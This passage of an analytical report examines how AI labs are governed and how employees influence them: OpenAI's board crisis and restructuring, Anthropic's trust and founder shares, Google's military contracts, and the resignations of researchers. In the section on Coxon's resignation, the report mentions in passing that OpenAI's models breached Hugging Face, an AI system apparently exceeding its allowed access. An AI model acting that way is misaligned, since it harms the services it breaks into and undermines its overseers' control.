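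On another reading, the design was sound but the directors handled the dismissal badly. They surprised their largest investor, gave employees almost no evidence and had no credible successor ready. Some of the evidence came out later. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. If employees had read the memo that weekend, they might have been slower to sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

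A review by the law firm WilmerHale for the new board partly supports this reading. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development.

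If that is right, the crisis didn't directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. A board that held back one release and could show staff the failed tests would probably get more support than one that dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why. The directors made their position much worse, but it was weak to begin with, and a better explanation wouldn't have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' financial interest.

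### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had a say because the nonprofit, a charity, would be giving up valuable assets. After discussions with them and criticism from former employees and others, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October.

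The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. It initially held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The cap on investors' returns is gone, so they now lose more when the company gives up profit.

The attorneys general also obtained conditions about safety, which they can try to enforce. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, and on safety and security questions the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes further than the ordinary duty of a benefit corporation. The main weakness is that the foundation can't supervise the company very independently when largely the same people run both. When the restructuring closed, everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's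 board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its check in a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Control works as follows:

1. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect future trustees.
2. The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.
3. A company that belongs to the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
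4. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. The trust can't dismiss him directly.

The founders' share is new. Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the stock listing in November 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the share votes, as Protos explains in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the public shareholders. The share starts to lapse once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days in a row. Anthropic would then wait 450 days and take it back without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, but the trust would keep its seats.

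Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to release a model sooner by voting out its board. Such protection is fairly common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Founders can use extra votes to protect a public purpose or just themselves.

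Anthropic's founders also have a large financial interest in its success. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which were worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price Zinner gives. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but each founder's remaining fifth would still be worth over $4 billion.

The trust's majority can be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists who had elected each director as of early October. The trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the board had split along those lines over a release, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have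 broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that might limit how the trust chooses directors was not public either. Without those documents, outsiders couldn't tell how large a majority would be needed or whose votes would count.

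Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. If his reading is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. That power guards against serious mistakes by the trustees, but it also means that trustees who want to stop a lucrative release may need the support of people who would profit from it.

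Business partners can put pressure on a company without holding votes, as Microsoft did. Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares that generally carry no votes. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the listing and still offers another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. None of them can elect a director, but a board that wanted to slow down would have to consider how they might respond.

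Anthropic describes the trust's members as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with these backgrounds may be good at noticing when managers mislead them, but they would need independent technical advice to judge whether a model's safeguards work.

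Some of that work falls to the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic has used an exemption in stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the board's nominations committee. A nominations committee made up of outsiders would make the board look more independent of the people it supervises.

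The trust has had no publicly known conflict with Anthropic's management, so nobody knows how it would fare in one. Its design is better than OpenAI's was in 2023 in at least one respect, since the trustees don't run the company day to day and can replace directors who fail. But the trustees would face the same problem as OpenAI's board did if most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Ethics councils and teams

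Directors meet only occasionally, and most product decisions never reach them. Companies have therefore set up councils and teams as well, to raise ethical problems earlier, though these usually have much less power than a board.

Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. One was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The council could only have given advice, so Google lost little by creating or closing it.

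Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, did substantial research, but managers decided what it could publish. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work.

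Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Whatever the merits of each case, Google lost both of the team's leaders within three months of a dispute over research critical of a technology important to its business. Internal critics are in a weak position when the managers responsible for a technology can stop criticism of it.

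Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in March 2023 during wider job cuts, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and only seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, a senior manager told staff that top executives were pressing hard to get the models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased its overall responsible AI staff. But it lost a team that had helped designers apply those rules to particular products.

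In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on control of superintelligent AI. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

### Who thinks they can stop a launch?

These cases became public because something went badly wrong. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied the ordinary work of ethics staff. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. They had approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. The sample may therefore leave out people with the most serious complaints, or people who were content and felt no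 need to talk.

The ethics staff met little open hostility. Engineers and product managers usually said they were happy to help, but the staff rarely had the authority or resources to make them follow through. Ali and colleagues identify three obstacles:

- **Launches:** Companies organised work around releasing products, so teams tended to neglect any ethical fix that would delay one.
- **Metrics:** Companies rewarded measurable results, and it is hard to measure a harm that didn't happen.
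- **Reorganisations:** Frequent changes to teams broke the relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people.

Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", a gap between a company's stated policies and its practices, or between those practices and their outcomes. Ethics staff tried to close the gap through personal persuasion, and took on considerable personal risk when they objected. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

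Ethics staff often saw product managers, who set a product's priorities and coordinate the people building it, as the decision-makers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs in several countries. The managers instead saw themselves as applying standards set by senior leaders, and some assumed that another team had already checked for ethical problems. One said that promotions depended on shipping products. If the ethics team waits for the product manager to act and the product manager assumes the ethics team has approved, a risky product can be released without anyone deciding that the risk is acceptable.

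In the survey, 77% said uncertainty about what responsible use of AI means was a problem for them or their team. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, but mostly cheap ones. While 47% had considered and protected data privacy, only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Smith and colleagues found that costly steps, such as audits or delaying a product, need backing from the organisation.

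Respondents whose leaders were committed to responsible AI, or whose companies had principles or policies on it, were more likely to report each practice in the survey. The strongest link was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues describe such testing as about 14 times more likely with a policy, but their figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 10% of respondents at companies without a policy reported testing, multiplying the odds by 14.4 would raise the share to about 62%, roughly six times as many. The link doesn't prove that policies cause testing, since a company that already cares about safety is likely to have both. Most respondents worked outside the technology industry, so the survey is better evidence about business in general than about frontier AI companies.

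Smith and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of German start-ups by Mona Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski, which found that ethical practices became established when firms treated them as a shared responsibility. Those firms drew on group decision-making from German corporate governance, which also gives employees board seats at many larger companies.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and news reports. For each company, Frimpong examines the ethics structures and their authority, the strength of competition, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what happened. All four had visible principles and review processes. Frimpong concludes that those processes lost influence as competition increased, because reviewers had less time, could often only advise, and shared responsibility with many other departments.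 Frimpong calls this loss of influence "ethics suppression". It differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show, because the reviewers may be sincere and the process may once have worked.

The explanation fits what ethics staff and product managers told the other researchers, but the study can't establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies under heavy competitive pressure that had already had public disputes, so there is no company without these conditions to compare them with. One researcher interpreted all the documents. Frimpong also acknowledges that conflict was less visible at Microsoft. Public documents miss most of the occasions when a reviewer quietly persuaded a team to fix something.

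OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 suggests that a published rule can give reviewers more weight. The company's framework already required safeguards at the Critical level, so the safety team didn't have to persuade each product manager separately. OpenAI's leaders could still have gone ahead without the safeguards, but only by breaking or rewriting the rule.

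## Where employees' influence comes from and why many stay silent

A company's leaders can quickly rewrite a safety rule, but they can't train or release a model without the staff who know how. Employees who think a decision is wrong can argue against it or leave. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why these two responses only sometimes strengthen each other.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

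Hirschman began with the puzzle of why the Nigerian railway gave poor service even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. The railway lost its most useful critics, and the lost revenue didn't make its managers act because the government covered its deficits.

Exit works when departures hurt an organisation enough that its managers look for the cause. Voice ranges from a private word with a manager to a public protest. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people stay and try to fix things when they could do better elsewhere. It gives voice time to work, but managers can safely ignore people they know will never leave.

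A threat to leave strengthens an employee's voice when managers believe it and don't want to lose the person. The threat also has to be conditional, because someone who has already decided to go gives the company no reason to change its plans. In the worked example, a threat like this raises h, the company's expected loss from releasing. Suppose h is 1.5, so the company releases whatever its rival does. Some researchers then say they will leave if the company releases. Their departure would be a loss of 1, and the company's leaders see an 80% chance that they mean it. This raises h to 2.3, and the company will now wait if it is more than 85% confident that its rival will wait too. Researchers at the rival could help raise that confidence by making the same threat there.

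Exit can also weaken voice, as it did on the railway. Suppose a training run needs at least 85 of a company's 100 researchers, and 20 of them think it is too dangerous. If all 20 refuse to work on it, the run can't go ahead. But if ten of them resign one at a time in the months before the run, and the company replaces them with people who don't object, the remaining ten can't stop it.

Hirschman also pointed out that people who leave an organisation can still suffer from the harm it does to the public. A customer who stops buying bad bread no longer has to eat it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. This gives employees a reason to stay and argue, but it can also trap them. Hirschman discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's government who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. The worse the policy became, the more they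 felt they had to stay to prevent something even worse. Their colleagues came to treat them as official doubters, whose predictable objections were easy to discount. An AI company that employs worried people and lets them voice their worries could end up discounting their objections in the same way, even if nobody intends it.

### What gives AI staff leverage

In 2019 Demis Hassabis said that AI researchers should vote with their feet, because they were in short supply and each therefore had a lot of power. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) opens with that remark and cites pay as evidence for it. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could then earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares.

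Researchers also know things outsiders don't. They see test results and near misses early, and they hear the arguments that a company leaves out of its published reports. Even an employee who reveals no secrets can tell a legislator which questions to ask. But some employees know more than others, and someone who prepares training data may know little about how the company decides on a release.

Staff also have some power over a company because it needs to recruit. A public resignation can put off candidates who have never met the person who resigned. This matters most to a company like Anthropic, which, according to Amodei, attracts many recruits through its responsible practices.

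The public is also more likely to believe people who speak against their own interests. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticised just as harshly. A forecast is harder to dismiss as marketing when the person making it has given up money, though it may still be wrong.

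### Do Belfield's conditions still hold?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, studied activism by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019, including the campaign against autonomous weapons and the staff protests at Google. He explained the activists' successes in two ways.

One explanation treats them as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should achieve. Nuclear strategists played this role before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Such a community persuades people more easily under five conditions:

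- the issue is prominent and uncertain
- the experts can reach decision-makers
- the issue is technical and there are respected data about it
- policy is still at an early stage
- the experts are credible and more united than their opponents

The first two conditions hold more strongly in 2026 than in 2020, since senators now respond to researchers' posts within a day. The others look weaker. Belfield noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons lacked data on harm from weapons not yet used, and researchers who warn about extinction have the same problem. He also expected the issue to become more political and the period of greatest influence to shrink. Trump's rejection of a slowdown and the open disagreement between Amodei and Jensen Huang fit that prediction.

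Belfield's other explanation is bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if no agreement is reached while avoiding or absorbing harm to oneself. Bargaining power also depends on five conditions.

| Condition | Belfield's view in 2020 | Frontier companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Needs constant upkeep and depends on consumers' goodwill, which helps staff | Much the same, though business customers matter more |
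| The structure of bargaining | Favours employers, because few staff have a union and many have signed nondisclosure agreements | Still favours employers |
| How the company does its work | Relies on skilled people who are hard to replace | Weakening as AI does more of the research |
| The job market | Demand for AI skills exceeds supply | Strong for leading researchers, weaker for many other engineers |
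| Commitment to acting together | Fairly high | Uneven |

Google, Meta and Microsoft announced more than 40,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, which made it riskier for an ordinary engineer to resign on principle. Leading AI researchers were in a stronger position. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed his description. Fewer employees therefore have leverage, and those who do have more to lose by annoying their employer.

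Belfield cited a small British survey as evidence of AI workers' commitment. In it, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, still described AI workers as skilled and mobile but thought their resistance had weakened in recent years. The resignations and the staff letter of 2026 suggest that some of that resistance has returned.

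Automation is probably the greater long-term threat to this leverage. Belfield assumed that a company couldn't carry on with a skeleton crew. In the training-run example, 20 objectors could stop the run because the company needed 85 of its 100 researchers. If AI agents let 60 people do the same work, the company can lose all 20 and still go ahead. Automation might give more power to the few people who can tell whether the agents' research is sound, but a company can keep a few people happy more easily than hundreds. Employees who want a lasting say over dangerous projects would therefore do better to ask for it while the company still needs most of them.

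### What happened to engineers who objected

Scarce skills don't guarantee influence, even in a good job market. *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, May 2022) told software engineers that they could find other work with little or no loss of pay if nobody addressed their concerns. It also asked readers to complete a survey about their ethical concerns, and the results were less encouraging.

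In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about software they had to work on, without defining "ethical", and sorted the answers into themes. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

What happened next depended heavily on how much of the business an objection called into question.

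| What the engineer objected to | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in software for simulating construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding locations in a way that could wrongly deny people insurance | The client dismissed a proposed fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | Telecoms equipment that might help the government spy on people | The engineer felt powerless because customers were already using it |
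| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it pointless to object, since the only remedy was to close the company |

Some engineers succeeded by presenting an ethical problem as a practical one. A researcher who worried about software that identifies people from their faces told managers that the team lacked the resources to build it. He steered the project towards the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. Another engineer refused outright to release a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update.

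Resignation had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left, and another engineer thought his project probably couldn't continue without him. But a third respondent said the company had hired someone else. He thought taking the contract and doing a bad job would have been more ethical.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so the study can't show how common those concerns are. It also relies on the engineers' own accounts. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time, and most were contractors, sold software to other businesses or worked outside the technology industry. A frontier researcher usually has more savings than these interviewees and more colleagues who share the same worries. But someone who objects to racing towards superintelligence is objecting to the whole business, and the engineers found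 that kind of concern hardest to resolve.

The study also challenges Belfield, who concluded that the AI community was organised and had a shared culture. None of the interviewees who worked on AI described themselves as organised or as part of such a culture. Widder and colleagues think Belfield generalised from the AI community's most privileged academic members. The two accounts are compatible if well-known researchers at a few companies can act together while most people who build AI systems can't.

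### Why people keep quiet

Regret is much more common than public protest. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo, which found that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The survey covered developers in general, and frontier AI researchers may feel differently.

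Money explains part of the gap. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them only after working for a set time. Someone with $2 million of shares due to vest next year has a strong reason not to resign before then. Even after the shares vest, an employee who still holds them loses money if their criticism lowers the company's value. A stock market listing can reduce this pressure, because employees who are free to sell their shares can afford to leave.

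Immigration rules can make it much riskier to object. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, get a different visa or leave the country. One of Widder's interviewees said people in this position take whatever work they can find. Others feared bad references. One, who worked in international aid, raised an ethical concern, and a director told him his career was more or less over in that sector, which is small, as frontier AI is.

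Employees may also stay silent because they agree with the company. In the resignation thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. Employees who sincerely believe this have no hidden objection to voice, so silence alone doesn't show that someone disagrees and is afraid to say so.

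Narrow jobs make it easier to leave ethical questions to somebody else. An engineer who makes training more efficient doesn't choose the release date and may assume that a safety team has checked the model. Product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues made similar assumptions. Friendly workplaces can also discourage objections. Some of Widder's respondents found it harder to object when they liked their boss, and one found it easier when he worked remotely.

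Some employees also stay silent because they think a replacement would do the work anyway. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, lost some of its chief executive's favourite employees over a contract with US immigration authorities, but the contract continued. One person's resignation often does change little. But if 100 people each stay for that reason, they may never find out that the company couldn't have replaced them all. Employees can't solve this problem by worrying privately, because nobody knows how many colleagues would join in.

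### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI since 2023. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, he raised his concerns with his managers at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role. He decided that even safety work there would feel like "being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*

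He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He didn't accuse Anthropic of specific wrongdoing, and he told Mills he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He also rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what researchers already say in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

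The posts drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Two safety researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google, also announced their resignations that week. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while the city considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

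Coxon's resignation probably drew far more attention to an argument that was already under way. Altman had talked about pacing in the summer, staff had asked for a coordinated slowdown in July, and the breach of Hugging Face had frightened many people. Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after the resignation and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The resignation didn't lead to binding federal rules that autumn, and Amodei was still asking Congress for them at the end of November.

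Some supporters of faster AI development called the resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said in an interview that he had decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, according to a profile published by Hindustan Times. Several of the groups that spread his message have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as a serious danger. These connections help explain why the message spread so fast, but they don't make it false.

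Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that five days after he resigned, Coxon told NBC that the companies' leaders wanted to slow down and that Congress should let them regulate themselves while it worked on longer-term rules. This proposal was milder than his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly, and the two are hard to reconcile unless the public reaction had changed what he expected the companies to do.

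### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson knew much more about how a company judges safety. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In September, before he left, he posted that OpenAI was changing by the day but he didn't know whether it was "changing fast enough", as Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* recounts.

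Robinson resigned later that month and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing a system, looking for problems and then strengthening its safeguards makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures get worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He blamed OpenAI's culture, which he thought rewarded extreme confidence, and said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

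According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary and was expanding its work with outside evaluators. It signed agreements with four evaluators in November. But Altman had promised in September to admit evaluators, and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before Robinson's essay appeared, so neither decision is good evidence that the essay changed anything.

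Robinson drew much less attention than Coxon, although he had helped to write the rules he was criticising. In his essay he admitted that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché". Resignations may lose credibility with the public as they become more common, since people learn less from each one. Later critics will probably need specific evidence to get the same attention, and disclosing it carries greater legal risk than giving a general warning.

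### Should a worried researcher quit?

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI, also spoke publicly without leaving. He wrote in a personal capacity that concern tends to increase with seniority inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

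If Hubinger stays, he can still run experiments on unreleased models and argue with the people who decide what to do with them. A successor might be less worried or less able. One reason to leave is that his presence might reassure colleagues, recruits and customers that the company has the problem under control, while the models keep getting more powerful. A researcher who stays can test this by asking what the company has done differently because of their objections. If nothing has changed after a year, they may have become one of Hirschman's official doubters.

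The answer also depends on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he at least stopped contributing to what he feared. Benton and Engels worked on safety, and their companies may now do less of the research that both men thought was needed. Robinson's case is harder to judge because OpenAI lost someone who cared whether its safety reports were honest, but he had concluded that careful reports couldn't make up for a careless culture.

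People tend to move their limits once they are inside an organisation, so a researcher who stays should write down in advance what would make them leave. That could be a release that breaks the company's safety framework or an order to hide a test result. The limit does more good if managers know about it, and more still if other people share it. Ten researchers who say beforehand that they will refuse a particular training run give the company more reason to change the run than if they resigned separately afterwards, when it would mainly have to replace them.

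## What employee campaigns have changed at technology companies

In early 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division jointly refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which keeps a customer's computers physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, but managers postponed it. At about the same time, a much larger staff campaign began against the Pentagon's Project Maven. People still cite that campaign as proof that technology workers can make a company give up a contract.

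### How Google came to leave Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts interpret footage from its 1,100 drones, so it could better target air strikes on the Islamic State. Google won a contract to supply machine learning that September. It tried to hide its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal, as The Intercept (2018) reported. News of the contract spread on Google's internal mailing lists early in 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept made it public in March.

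Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By 4 April more than 3,100 people had signed, including dozens of senior engineers, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). The count later passed 4,000, according to *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). Nearly a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of support.

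Executives at first played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract.

There is a strong case for crediting Google's staff with its decision not to renew the Maven contract. No law forbade the contract, no large investors are known to have objected, and the customer wanted Google to continue. Greene said that Google wouldn't choose Maven again because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Journalists made the backlash much worse for Google, but they relied heavily on what employees told them.

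The staff still got less than they asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019. The principles it published on 7 June 2018 banned AI weapons but allowed it to keep working with the military, as casilli.fr's *An open letter to tell Google* (2018) pointed out.

The campaign didn't stop Maven either. Palantir took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. Palantir's Maven system now helps American forces identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google's departure may have delayed the programme, but nobody has shown by how much.

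Google returned to military work gradually. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. By 2024 it had government approval to handle top-secret data on an air-gapped version of its cloud, the kind of system the nine engineers had refused to help build. It dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

In 2018, Google's staff gave the company a reputation for backing out, and that reputation outlasted the pledge. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a military contract in 2018. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the report at length.

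### The classified agreement of April 2026

After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, Google negotiated to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. On 27 April, more than 600 employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google wouldn't know how the military was using its models and couldn't stop harmful uses, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 of them were directors or vice-presidents. News that Google had signed the deal came out within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

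Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It also states that Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any technical safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Google called the deal a responsible way to support national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

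By early May about 1,000 people had signed the letter, or about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 employees Google's parent company had by then, compared with nearly 5% of 85,000 in 2018. The drop probably overstates the loss of support. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard of the letter or the deal, because Google had never clearly told them about it.

Google had also made it harder for employees to find each other. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that campaign. She thought layoffs had weakened staff as well. Employees disagreed with each other, too. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who opposed the contracts, said many colleagues accepted the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China, according to the newsletter HR NEWS.

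Google gave way to its employees in 2018 but held firm in 2026, and money alone doesn't explain the difference. Pentagon deals with the leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026), which is less than Google had once hoped to earn from Maven in a single year. But refusing had become more dangerous, because the government had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms and other companies had accepted them. In the worked example, a company that waits while its rival releases gets 1. If a blacklisting cuts that to −1, the company will wait alone only if h is above 6, instead of above 4. Even a staff campaign as large as the one in 2018 might therefore not have been enough to make Google refuse.

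### One researcher's plan to stop the deal

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thought petitions and even a mass resignation of engineers would fail. He reasoned that Google could replace 100 ordinary engineers but not a handful of stars, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of Gemini's leaders. In 2018, Dean had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

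Turner collected about 250 signatures asking Dean to act, and found several senior employees who signalled they would back him. He also drafted 25 pages of contract terms to give Dean something specific to demand. Under these terms, a review body would advise on contracts, and a yearly report to all AI employees would show whether Google had overruled it. This was meant to stop Google from quietly weakening the safeguards, as it had its principles.

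In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. According to the New York Times, Google employees' involvement in the brief added to some officials' worries that the company might back out again. But Google still signed the deal. Turner doesn't think Dean used his full influence to stop it, though Turner won't reveal what they discussed over lunch. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asked senior policy staff to evaluate the draft terms, and Turner never received their assessment.

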